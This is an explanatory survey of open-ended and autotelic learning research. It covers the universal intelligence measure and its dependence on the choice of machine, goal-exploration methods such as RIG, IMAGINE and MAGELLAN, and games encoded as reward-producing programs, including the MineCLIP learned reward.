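A rough calculation shows how long an unsteered search could take to reach a human activity. Suppose the shortest candidate that defines a simple card game and changes the solver so that it can play is 1,000 bits long, the equivalent of 125 characters of text. PowerPlay wouldn't start running it until the budget reached 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹. Later candidates can be shorter because they can call programs stored in earlier rounds, but this helps only if some of those programs are useful for card games.

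### Scoring an agent on every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to score an agent that matches this all-inclusive task space. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ. Each environment includes its own rewards, so it is a complete task. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

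There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit description about one in a million. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, because they want the score to reward agents that apply it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition.

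By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can't exploit even simple patterns in the others. It scores lower than a basic program that tracks which actions have led to reward. The formula defines intelligence, but any practical test has to approximate it because no program can compute K exactly.

### The weights depend on the language

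A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 on a task about lists and 0.2 on a task about logical rules, and agent B does the reverse. In a language designed for lists, the two tasks might take 3 and 6 bits to describe. Weighting each by 2^(−length), A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 ≈ 0.116 on these two tasks and B scores 0.2/8 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.039. In a language designed for logic, the lengths might be reversed, and B would win by the same margin. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, name Lisp and Prolog as real languages that would favour lists and logical rules respectively.

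Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem. They note that a fixed translator program can convert any such language into any other, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. This limit is weak, since a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. They expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but say that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one machine.

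Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is much worse. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on whichever machine defines it. A second machine could give a weight of 0.999 to one environment, in which the original AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On this second machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

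Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine makes the policy's score as close to the maximum as you like. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and gives no reward after that.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural. A natural one might be fair, but nobody has managed to say what a natural machine is. One attempt searched for a stable set of weights over all machines, based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such weights exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

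Another response is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can keep AIXI from getting stuck because of bad weights. The score still depends just as much on the machine.

Legg and Veness accept that somebody has to choose the machine. They write that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that the most heavily weighted challenges are the ones an agent is likely to meet. Such a machine would be much harder to build, so for their own test they chose a very simple language called BF, which has eight symbols. Their reply is sensible, but it makes the score depend on human judgement about which tasks matter.

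PowerPlay depends on its language in the same way. A search that starts with short programs will find list tasks early in a list language and logic tasks early in a logic language. The space includes every computable task either way, but the language largely determines which tasks the system reaches in a realistic amount of time.

### Three problems with an unguided search

Jiang and colleagues consider PowerPlay's random search computationally infeasible. They imagine replacing it with a large generative model that writes task programs and is trained to favour those the current agent can learn from. They expect this to fail in three ways if nothing else guides it.

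The first problem is that most of the programs would be malformed, so finding one that runs might take a huge number of attempts. This seems the easiest problem to fix. Legg and Veness chose BF partly because every program in it is valid. After they added a rule that stops a program once it tries to write too much, about 90% of random programs produced output within the limit of 1,000 steps per turn. They still had to discard programs that ran too long or had no instructions for reading input or writing output.

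The second problem is that a program that runs can still be meaningless to people. A random BF program reads a few numbers and returns a few others, and it is unlikely to resemble booking a train or cooking an egg. A different language can't fix this unless it already makes programs for the activities people care about more likely.

The third problem is that the search may stay in a small region of the space of tasks once it finds tasks that work. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps producing new mazes. The agent struggles with each maze and then solves it, so by many measures it keeps improving, but it only learns to solve mazes.

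### Learning potential, diversity and grounding

Their remedy is to choose the task m with the highest value of

C(m, π) + α Σᵢ D(m, mᵢ) − Σₖ βₖ G(m, sₖ)

The first term, C, is the task's learning potential for the current policy π. It should be high if the agent doesn't yet fully succeed, can efficiently learn to do better, and won't have to learn behaviour that conflicts with other tasks. For example, a button that confirms a purchase in one simulated shop shouldn't cancel it in another. Regret is one possible estimate of C. Because C changes as the agent learns, the system has to keep recalculating it.

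The second term rewards diversity by adding up the distances between m and the best tasks found so far, m₁, m₂ and so on, so another maze scores lower. The number α sets the term's weight.

The last term, which Jiang and colleagues call grounding, subtracts the distance between m and each seed task sₖ, weighted by βₖ. The seed tasks represent what people want the agent to be able to do. Starting near working seed programs also makes malformed programs less likely. D and G can be different measures of distance.

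Take the virtual assistant from their running example. Suppose its only seed task is booking a direct train, and the only task on its list of best finds is booking a return ticket. The system is considering three candidates. With made-up scores, α = 0.5 and a grounding weight of 1, the results are:

| Candidate task | Learning potential | Distance from best find | Distance from seed | Potential + diversity | Full score |
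|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a train journey with one change | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Book a hotel room near the station | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Click every pixel whose coordinates add up to a prime number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.35 |

The pixel task has the most learning potential, and the diversity term increases its lead because the task is unlike anything the assistant has done. Grounding then subtracts 1.0 from its score, which leaves the hotel task with the highest score.

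The result is sensitive to the grounding weight. At a weight of 0.5, the pixel task scores highest, with 0.85 to the hotel task's 0.65. At 3, the train journey with one change comes first, and the assistant learns little beyond what it could already do. The hotel task wins only if the weight is between about 0.83 and 1.67. Jiang and colleagues leave open how strong grounding should be and how the weights should change over time. They warn that strong grounding can make the search miss useful stepping stones, since tasks that look irrelevant sometimes lead to simpler and better solutions.

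Another problem is that the formula adds up a task's distances from all the seeds. If the seeds are as different as booking trains and writing poems, a task similar to one seed still gets a large penalty for being far from the other. Using only the distance to the nearest seed would avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues present the criterion as a direction for research and don't offer a working method for pursuing it.

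### Who chooses the seeds?

Any general-purpose programming language can express every computable task, so the hard part is choosing among them. The criterion relies on people for much of that choice, because somebody has to pick the seed tasks. If all the seeds came from online shopping, a task about comforting a friend would start with a large penalty, however useful it might be.

The distance measure matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the text of one program into another. The program for the pixel task might reuse nearly all of the seed's code for opening a browser and clicking. If that cut its distance from the seed to 0.2, its full score would rise to 1.15 and the task would win easily, although nobody wants it done. They also suggest comparing programs by their positions in a pretrained model's internal representation.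 If people wrote the programs the model was trained on, these distances would partly reflect what people have found worth programming.

Grounding is a less restrictive kind of human design than XLand's vocabulary. A task far from every seed is only at a disadvantage, and enough learning potential can make up for it. People can also change the seeds and their weights during training. But somebody still has to notice when the tasks people care about change, or the system needs another source of judgement about what people find worthwhile. Later systems use language models for this.

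## Agents that build their own goal space from experience

The grounding that Jiang and colleagues propose needs people to pick the seed tasks. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and their colleagues, many of them at the French research institute Inria, try to get goals from the agent's own experience instead. Their model is the young child, who sets itself small problems all day. They call an agent that sets its own goals "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

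An agent that invents goals has to learn a compact description (or encoding) of each goal and a function that measures progress towards it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* adds that the agent must also learn which encodings stand for valid goals and which goal to try next. Few systems learn all four. The survey calls an agent autotelic even if it only chooses its own goals, so it includes XLand, where people fixed the whole goal language.

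### One round of goal exploration

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer tested the basic method on a real robot arm with two joysticks in front of it. The right joystick steers a toy robot, which can hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed controls a light, and the ball sets off a sound when it touches the edge of its arena. The arm's program starts with no information about these effects. A goal is a five-second path for one object, and the reward is minus the distance between the target path and the actual one.

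One round goes like this:

1. **Sample a goal.** The program picks an object and a target path for it.
2. **Act.** It looks up the past movement whose result came closest to the target, adds some random variation and runs it.
3. **Score.** It computes the reward from the path that the object took.
4. **Relabel.** It stores the movement with everything that happened, so that the movement can count towards other goals.
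5. **Update.** It revises its estimate of how fast it is improving with that object.
6. **Choose again.**

Relabelling makes failures useful. Suppose the goal is to push the ball 10 cm to the right and the ball rolls 6 cm to the left. The reward is −16 for the original goal but 0 for the goal "6 cm to the left", so the program has found a movement that exactly achieves a goal it wasn't pursuing. It can rescore old movements against any new goal without moving the arm again.

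Each run lasted 5,000 movements, or about ten hours. A program that set goals only for the ball explored no more than an arm making random movements, because it hadn't yet learned to reach the joysticks. Programs that set goals for all the objects explored much more, and only they discovered the light and the sound. Practice with one object helped them reach the next. Random movements almost never touched the right joystick, but about 5% of attempts to move the left joystick touched the right one, and about 15% of attempts to move the right joystick moved the toy robot.

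### Learning progress

Ideally, an agent would practise the goals on which it is about to improve. It can't measure future improvement, so it uses recent improvement as a guide. If P(g) is the agent's probability of success at goal g, its absolute learning progress is

ALP(g) = | P_now(g) − P_earlier(g) |

Take three goals for the robot arm, and suppose that the agent spends 80% of its attempts in proportion to learning progress and 20% on goals picked at random:

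| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to the left (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Push the ball to the edge (improving) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 86.7% |
| Push the ball out of the room (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

The formula uses the absolute value so that the agent also notices forgetting. If success at the first goal fell from 0.95 to 0.80, its ALP would be 0.15 and its share would rise to about 37%. The random attempts are necessary because an impossible goal and one that is merely too hard for now both show zero progress, and the agent can tell them apart only by trying them again later.

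A simpler rule would reward the agent for surprise, meaning errors in its predictions. This rule fails on noise, as with the noisy television. The best possible forecast for a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6, so every throw is equally surprising, and an agent that seeks surprise could keep throwing forever. Its forecasts stop improving, however, so its learning progress falls to zero. Filters that select goals of medium difficulty have a similar weakness, because a goal that depends on a coin toss has a success rate of 50% however long the agent practises.

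Noise also affects learning progress, because the agent estimates it from a limited number of attempts. If the agent compares its last ten attempts at the coin-toss goal with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average by chance alone. With 100 attempts in each group, the average difference drops to about 0.06.

The robot experiment supports setting many kinds of goal, but it gives only weak support for using learning progress to choose among them. The arm could not control eight of the 15 objects, including two that moved about at random. An agent that picked objects at random therefore wasted about half its goals, but it explored about as widely as the agent guided by learning progress. Forestier and colleagues ran each method only three times, so they could have missed a modest difference.

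### Goals from images

The robot arm's designers gave it the list of objects and the way to measure their paths. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had a robot learn its goal space from camera images. Their method, RIG, starts with random movements and trains a variational autoencoder on the resulting images. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers while the other rebuilds the image from the list. RIG then draws a random list of numbers, z_g, and treats it as a goal. If e(s) is the encoding of the current image s, the reward is

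r = −‖ e(s) − z_g ‖

so the robot earns more as the encoding of what it sees gets closer to the goal.

Distances between encodings follow the real arrangement of objects more closely than pixel-by-pixel differences between the images do. A reward based on pixel differences wouldn't work, because once a small object no longer overlaps its target position, moving it further away changes no more pixels. The reward would be the same at five centimetres as at fifty.

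RIG mostly picks goals that resemble images the robot has seen often, and a robot that moves at random rarely sees an open door. *Skew-Fit* (2019) makes rarely seen images more likely to be chosen as goals. In a comparison on a real robot, the robot began to open a door only after five hours with RIG alone. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. Nobody had written a reward function for opening doors, but at test time people supplied a picture of the open door as the goal.

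Some of the images can come from observations of another agent rather than the agent's own movements, as in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018).

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Another family of methods doesn't set target states. It gives the agent a set of numbered skills and rewards it for making them distinguishable. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the state and guesses which skill the agent is using. The agent earns more when the guess is right, so the discriminator serves as the reward function. In effect, the method maximizes the mutual information between the skill Z and the state S:

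I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is what remains afterwards. With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is 2 bits. If the state always identifies the skill, H(Z | S) is 0 and the agent gets the maximum of 2 bits.

An agent can reach this maximum without learning much. A four-legged robot could stand still and hold one knee at four different angles, and the discriminator would never make a mistake. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (Meier and Mujika, 2022) reports results for DIAYN, a well-known method of this kind, on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The score measures how much the choice of skill determines the robot's speed along one axis. DIAYN scored 0.07 when its discriminator received everything the robot senses, and 1.12 when people restricted the discriminator to two velocities. Most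 of DIAYN's success on this measure therefore came from people choosing which differences the discriminator could use.

### Reward functions that are neural networks

Meier and Mujika tried to do without this help. Their system alternates between training a policy and training a reward network, which takes an observation and returns a reward. Once a policy can collect the current reward, the system runs it, then takes random actions for a while, and records the states visited in each phase. The next reward network learns to give a low score to every state that any policy so far has visited and a high score to the new states that the random actions reached. A new policy then starts from what the previous one learned and trains on the new reward.

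In a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a danger zone that sends the agent back to the start, a random walk would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to reach the far corner. The system reached it after roughly 40 reward functions, and building on earlier policies was essential. Agents trained on the same sequence of reward functions, each missing one of the three methods for passing on what earlier policies had learned, got stuck after an average of 19 to 29 reward functions.

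On Ant, the method scored 1.33 on the speed measure without any hints, higher than DIAYN scored with them. On a simpler two-legged robot, DIAYN with hints scored higher, 1.82 to 1.40. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the method learned 50 skills without seeing the standard reward for running. The best of them scored 9,092 on that reward, and an agent trained directly on it needed 55 million steps to do as well. This comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the 50 skills, and the researchers used the standard reward to find the best one.

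A neural network can represent almost any function of what the agent observes, so it can express a great many goals. But the system only proposes rewards that the agent can reach with a few random actions after following its last policy, so the search follows a single path. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to collect a key, open a door and reach a fourth room, but it explored only one of the two exits from the first room.

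### IMAGINE and goals made of words

The goals in all these systems stay close to what the agent has already experienced. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses language to create goals that go further beyond that experience. Its agent, IMAGINE, controls a hand in a flat simulated world with animals, plants, furniture, food and water. At the end of each episode, a simulated "social partner" describes what the agent has done, for instance "grasp red lion". The agent adds the sentence to its list of goals. From these descriptions, it learns a reward function that predicts whether a sentence fits a scene.

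The agent then makes new sentences by swapping words. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a sentence it has never heard. The learned reward function scores attempts at the new goal, so the partner doesn't need to know about it.

The agent made up the goal of growing plants, which its partner had never mentioned. At first, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it had learned to do with animals. Only water makes plants grow in this world, and the learned reward function rewarded only water. Once the agent started practising its imagined goals, it brought water more and more often.

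IMAGINE succeeded 76% of the time on test sentences that combined known words in ways the partner never had, compared with 51% for the same agent without imagined goals. Random strings of known words brought no significant gain, so the benefit came from sensible recombination. Fewer than half of the imagined goals were achievable, and the agent spent some of its time on impossible ones, such as feeding furniture. The gain also depended on an architecture that processes each object separately with the same network. With a network that processed the whole scene at once, success stayed near 15% with or without imagination.

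*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) distinguishes two ways an agent uses language. It adopts goals by listening to other people, and it uses the same words to invent goals of its own. Colas and colleagues connect this to an argument from developmental psychology that language lets children absorb in a few years what their culture took thousands of years to work out. One of the survey's examples is knitting a pullover for a friend's birthday, a goal that someone who had never heard of birthdays would not think of just by looking at wool.

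The argument is plausible, but IMAGINE tests only a small part of it. The partner is a short program with three verbs (go, grasp, grow) and 256 achievable goals, so the agent has very little culture to absorb. Word-swapping can't produce a word the agent hasn't heard. The partner also helps by placing the objects needed for the chosen goal in the scene before each episode.

### MAGELLAN and learning progress over thousands of goals

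Language can express so many goals that measuring learning progress on each is impractical. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text-only world based on IMAGINE's. Each goal is an instruction plus a starting scene. Of the 25,000 goals used, 80% were impossible, usually because the scene lacked something the agent needed. Only 0.1% were of the hardest kind, growing a carnivore, which requires growing other things first.

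The agent was a small language model trained for 500,000 episodes. Divided evenly among the goals, these episodes would allow only 20 attempts at each, too few to separate progress from luck. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. It saves old versions of this predictor and estimates learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and an older one. Goals with similar meanings get similar predictions, so practising one goal also updates the estimates for similar goals the agent has never tried.

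Among the methods that didn't need experts to group the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A method with expert groups learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly learn to avoid. On unseen goals, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average and the expert method's by 0.09. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53 because it had no information about goals the agent hadn't practised.

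The Little-Zoo result is better evidence than the robot arm result that choosing goals by learning progress helps. Half of the arm's goals were worth trying, so random choice was good enough. In Little-Zoo, random choice wastes four attempts in five and reaches a carnivore goal once in a thousand. MAGELLAN doesn't add goals itself, though. In one test, Gaven and colleagues replaced the whole set with new goals they supplied partway through training, and the agent adapted well when it was already making progress on similar goals.

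### How much do the designers still decide?

All these systems learn something that XLand's designers wrote by hand, but each leaves a good deal to people:

| System | What it learns | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Which movements produce which paths, which objects to practise with | The list of objects, the distance measure |
| RIG and Skew-Fit | The encoding of images | The camera, the autoencoder's training objective, the use of distance as reward |
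| DIAYN | What each skill does, how to recognise it | The number of skills, often the parts of the state that count |
| Neural reward functions | Each reward function | The rule for making the next one, what the network sees |
| IMAGINE | The meaning of sentences, the reward function | The partner's vocabulary, the features of objects, the word-swapping rule |
| MAGELLAN | Predictions of its own success | All the goals, the test for success |

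The training objective can matter as much as the sensors. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images, so losing a detail that covers few pixels, such as whether a small warning light is on, adds little to its error, even if people would care about that detail most.

An agent like RIG can't pursue a goal that its encoding leaves out. Suppose two situations, s₁ and s₂, have the same encoding, so e(s₁) = e(s₂). Then for every goal z_g,

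−‖ e(s₁) − z_g ‖ = −‖ e(s₂) − z_g ‖

and no goal in the space rewards one situation more than the other. If a robot has a camera but no microphone, a door that it has opened quietly looks the same as one that it has opened with a bang. The robot may open the door quietly by accident, but it can't set out to do so.

Designers can deliberately limit an agent's goals by removing things from what it observes. In Montezuma's Revenge, Meier and Mujika's agent first learned to lose all its lives, because that changed the life counter on the screen. When the researchers cut the counter out of the image, the agent explored the rooms instead.

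Encodings can change during an agent's life. RIG keeps training its autoencoder on the new images the robot collects, so a part of the room that first looked like a blur can later become a precise goal. But the new goals are still pictures from the same camera, and Sigaud and colleagues' second-order open-endedness would also require new kinds of goal space. *Open-Ended Learning*, the 2018 robotics paper, comes closer in one respect, because its agent would build a new description of states and actions for each task, but Sigaud and colleagues object that the agent still gets its reward functions from outside.

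Instruments and language can extend an agent's goals beyond what its own senses detect. People can't sense radio waves, but they set themselves goals about radio because instruments turn the waves into something they can see or hear and language lets them describe what they want to achieve. An autotelic robot would need both. If a partner taught the camera-only robot the word "quietly", it could state the goal of opening the door quietly, but it couldn't check whether it had succeeded.

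## Games that people invent, written as scoring programs

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) takes its goals from people, whereas the agents in the last section got theirs from their own sensors or a simulated partner. The researchers asked adults to make up games, then wrote a computer language that could express the rules. This is the most direct test so far of whether a formal language can express the goals that people invent. It is also narrow, because every game had to be for one player, in one simulated room, with a score.

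### Collecting the games

The room looks like a child's bedroom, with balls, blocks, a bin, a bed, a desk and small objects such as mugs and pencils. Participants, recruited online, could walk around, pick things up and throw them. After thinking of a game, they described its rules and scoring in their own words. They then played it and could revise it.

Davidson and colleagues kept 98 games. They left out eight that broke the rules of the experiment, six duplicates, six that were unclear and two that were too complex (one referred to the simulator's controls, and the other had several levels).

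Eighty of the games involved throwing something. Most of the others involved stacking blocks or putting objects in particular places. The participants relied on common sense about physics. For example, a few had the player throw blocks, but nobody asked for a stack of balls.

Participants also based their games on the objects in front of them. *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes three versions of the room with different toys. Only 23% of the games that people invented in the medium version would work in the version with the fewest objects. Much of the furniture was the same in all three, so participants could easily have invented games that would work in any of them, such as walking laps around the room. Adding objects to a simulator therefore seems to change which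 goals people think of, as well as which ones are possible.

### How the language works

A game's program has up to four parts. An optional setup describes how to arrange the room, such as putting the bin on the bed. The "preferences" describe events to look for during play, and the scoring rule turns counts of these events into points. The program can also specify when the game ends.

Events consist of predicates, as in XLand. There are about two dozen, including "the player holds this object", "this object is moving" and "this object is on that one". XLand computes its reward from the current state alone, but this language also has operators for time:

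- **once**: a condition is true at one moment.
- **hold**: a condition stays true until the next one in the sequence comes true.
- **hold-while**: a condition stays true while other things happen in a given order.
- **at-end**: a condition is true when the game finishes.

In one participant's game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking the lamp or the computers. The program uses "hold" to require that the player is on the rug and the lamp and computers are unbroken while the block is in the air. "Knock before entering the house" would be just as easy to express, given a door and a predicate for being inside, whereas in XLand it took a production rule and an extra object.

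### Scoring a short run of play

In another participant's game, the player throws a dodgeball into a bin. Each success earns a point, but "you lose 1 point every 5 throws". In readable form, Davidson and colleagues' program for this game is:

```
HIT, for any dodgeball:
    at one moment, the player is holding the ball
    then the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it
    then the ball is still and inside the bin

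THROW, for any dodgeball:
    at one moment, the player is holding the ball
    then the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it
    then the ball is still

score = (number of HITs) − (number of THROWs) / 5
```

Suppose the player throws twice and hits the bin the first time:

| Moment | Holding the ball? | Ball moving? | Ball in the bin? | What the program counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | |
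| 2 | No | Yes | No | |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | One HIT, one THROW |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | |
| 6 | No | No | No | One THROW |

The score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The program differs slightly from the game the participant described. It takes off a fifth of a point for each throw, but under the participant's rule the player loses a whole point after every fifth throw, so the score after two throws should still be 1. The program also counts a ball that the player drops while standing over the bin, because a drop also meets the conditions for a HIT. Another participant's game avoids this problem by making the player stand a metre away.

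### What the translation left out

The researchers translated the games by hand and added elements to the language when a game didn't fit. The language therefore covers these 98 games partly because it was designed around them. The researchers also excluded games that needed too much subjective judgement, which would be the hardest to express in a formal language. A stricter test would be to fix the language first and then collect new games.

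The researchers checked the programs against recordings of people playing. The 98 programs contain 249 components, meaning setup conditions and preferences, and at least one participant satisfied 226 of them. Of the other 23, 11 were possible to satisfy but very difficult. The remaining 12 used rare conditions that the researchers hadn't added to the scoring software, so it couldn't yet check these parts of the games, although the programs could express them.

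Only 56 of the 98 participants satisfied every component of the program for their own game, though 86 satisfied at least one. The recordings don't show whether the 42 who missed a component played badly, didn't try very hard, or had programs that misstated their games.

A follow-up study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), collected 394 goals in a two-dimensional game where players launch a ball at bins, boxes and conveyor belts. Participants scored their own attempts, so the researchers could compare these scores with the programs' scores. A language model drafted the programs and the researchers corrected them. However, they had to adapt the programming language to the new game, and they told participants to invent objectively measurable goals. Neither this dataset nor the original study's can therefore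 show how many of the goals people invent would be hard to translate into programs if nobody asked for a score.

### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games. It searches for many different games that score highly on a fitness function, which estimates how human-like a game is.

The fitness function describes a game g by 89 numbers, φ₁(g) to φ₈₉(g), each between 0 and 1. Some measure the program's size or whether it uses every object it mentions. Two measure how many of its conditions people had satisfied in the recordings, which is a rough test of whether the game is physically possible. The fitness is a weighted sum:

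f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

To learn the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random part of its program and growing a random replacement. The result is usually grammatical but odd. Training then adjusts the weights so that the human game, g⁺, scores higher than its damaged rivals, g₁⁻, g₂⁻ and so on, by minimizing

−log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σₖ exp f(gₖ⁻) ) ]

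If a human game has a fitness of 2 and two damaged copies have 1 and 0, the fraction in brackets is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the human game's fitness to 3 cuts the loss to 0.17.

The search uses the MAP-Elites algorithm to keep an archive of games sorted into 2,000 slots. A game's slot depends on how many preferences it has, whether it has a setup, and which of nine typical preferences (such as throwing a ball into the bin) its own preferences resemble. At each step, the algorithm picks a game from the archive and changes part of it at random or swaps in a part of another game. It keeps the new game if its slot is empty or the game already there has lower fitness.

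The search started from random programs, not human games. After about 6.1 million candidates, it had filled the archive, and half of the games had higher fitness than the median human game.

For comparison, the researchers drew the same number of programs directly from the language's grammar, using each element about as often as people had. These programs filled only 251 slots, and just 11 of the 6.1 million passed a basic check for coherence. This result matches Jiang and colleagues' expectation that an unguided search over programs would produce mostly nonsense, even though researchers had designed this language for bedroom games.

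Under Jiang and colleagues' criterion, the fitness function provides grounding and the archive provides diversity. No part of the system measures learning potential, because no agent trained on the games. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding learning progress or a similar measure to the fitness function.

People may also judge a game by imagining what it would be like to play, which the fitness function doesn't do. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025) models invention in two stages. A language model for code estimates how likely a person is to propose a game, given the games that person has seen. A second model then simulates a novice playing it to estimate whether it would be fun.

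### How people rated the games

A hundred new participants rated 30 human games and 60 generated ones without knowing which were which. Half of the generated games were "matched", meaning that each came from the same slot of the archive as one of the human games. The other half were "unmatched", from slots that no human game occupied. GPT-4 turned all the programs into English, including those for the human games. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

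| Question | Human games | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you that you understand it? | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| How fun would it be to play? | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| How creatively designed is it? | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| How human-like is it? | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Davidson and colleagues found no significant difference between human and matched games on any of their seven questions. They call the two indistinguishable, which slightly overstates the result. Raters disagreed a lot, which makes small differences hard to detect. When the researchers adjusted for fitness, the gap in human-likeness grew and only just missed significance (p = 0.056). The human games also got low ratings, perhaps because the descriptions GPT-4 wrote from the programs sounded unnatural.

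The matched games weren't copies of each other. In the median pair, of the recordings of play that satisfied part of either game, only 18% satisfied part of both.

The unmatched games were clearly worse. In one, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin. The parts make sense separately but not together. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers excluded the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness from the analysis.

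This weakness matters a great deal for open-ended learning because the human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 slots, so nearly all the new kinds of games are in the other 1,953. The fitness function still works to some extent in those slots, as unmatched games with higher fitness got higher ratings for fun and human-likeness. Across all the games, though, higher fitness went with lower ratings for creativity. The function gave its highest scores to simple throwing games, the most common kind in the data. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, the journal version of the 2024 paper, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge signs that the function overfitted the human examples.

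### Minecraft tasks without a scoring program

Much of what people build is harder to define than a stack of blocks. *MineDojo* (2022) offers thousands of tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things out of blocks. It divides them into "programmatic" tasks, which have a program that checks success from the game's data, and "creative" tasks, which don't. To check whether a player has collected wool, for example, a program can look at the player's inventory. Building a haunted house is a creative task because, although the game records the position of every block, nobody has specified which arrangements count as a haunted house.

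For the creative tasks, *MineDojo* proposes a learned reward function called MineCLIP, trained on captioned YouTube videos of people playing Minecraft. The model turns each short clip and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. The reward for a goal such as "build a haunted house" then depends on how well recent video of the agent matches those words, so nobody has to write a separate reward function for each goal.

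MineCLIP's scores agreed well with people's judgements of the creative tasks, and agents trained with it performed strongly. MineCLIP is therefore useful for comparing attempts automatically.

It is less clear how far an agent can safely maximize the score. People and the model may agree about ordinary attempts but disagree about the strange ones an agent finds by maximizing it. The front wall of a haunted house, with nothing behind it, could match the description as well as a whole house if the camera never goes round the back. The captions also match the videos only loosely, because people who film themselves playing often talk about something other than what is on the screen. A short clip also can't show whether a tower will still be standing in an hour.

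A learned judge of this kind therefore makes more goals checkable, but less reliably than a program that counts wool. (Minecraft is also where Voyager, an agent that a later section covers, uses a language model to choose its own tasks.)

### Arbitrary goals

Psychologists commonly distinguish between things that people try to bring about and things that they try to avoid. A scoring language can express both by putting "not" in front of a condition, as in the game about not breaking the lamp. What a goal is about and why anyone would adopt it make more difference to a formal language than this distinction does.

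Many human goals have no obvious use. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that such goals are valuable even when foolish or impossible. A goal gives people something to test their plans against, which can lead them to ideas they wouldn't have reached from what they already knew. Those ideas can then be useful for other goals. Parking in every space requires a map and a record of the spaces already used, and the same method would help an inspector who has to check every lamp post in a town.

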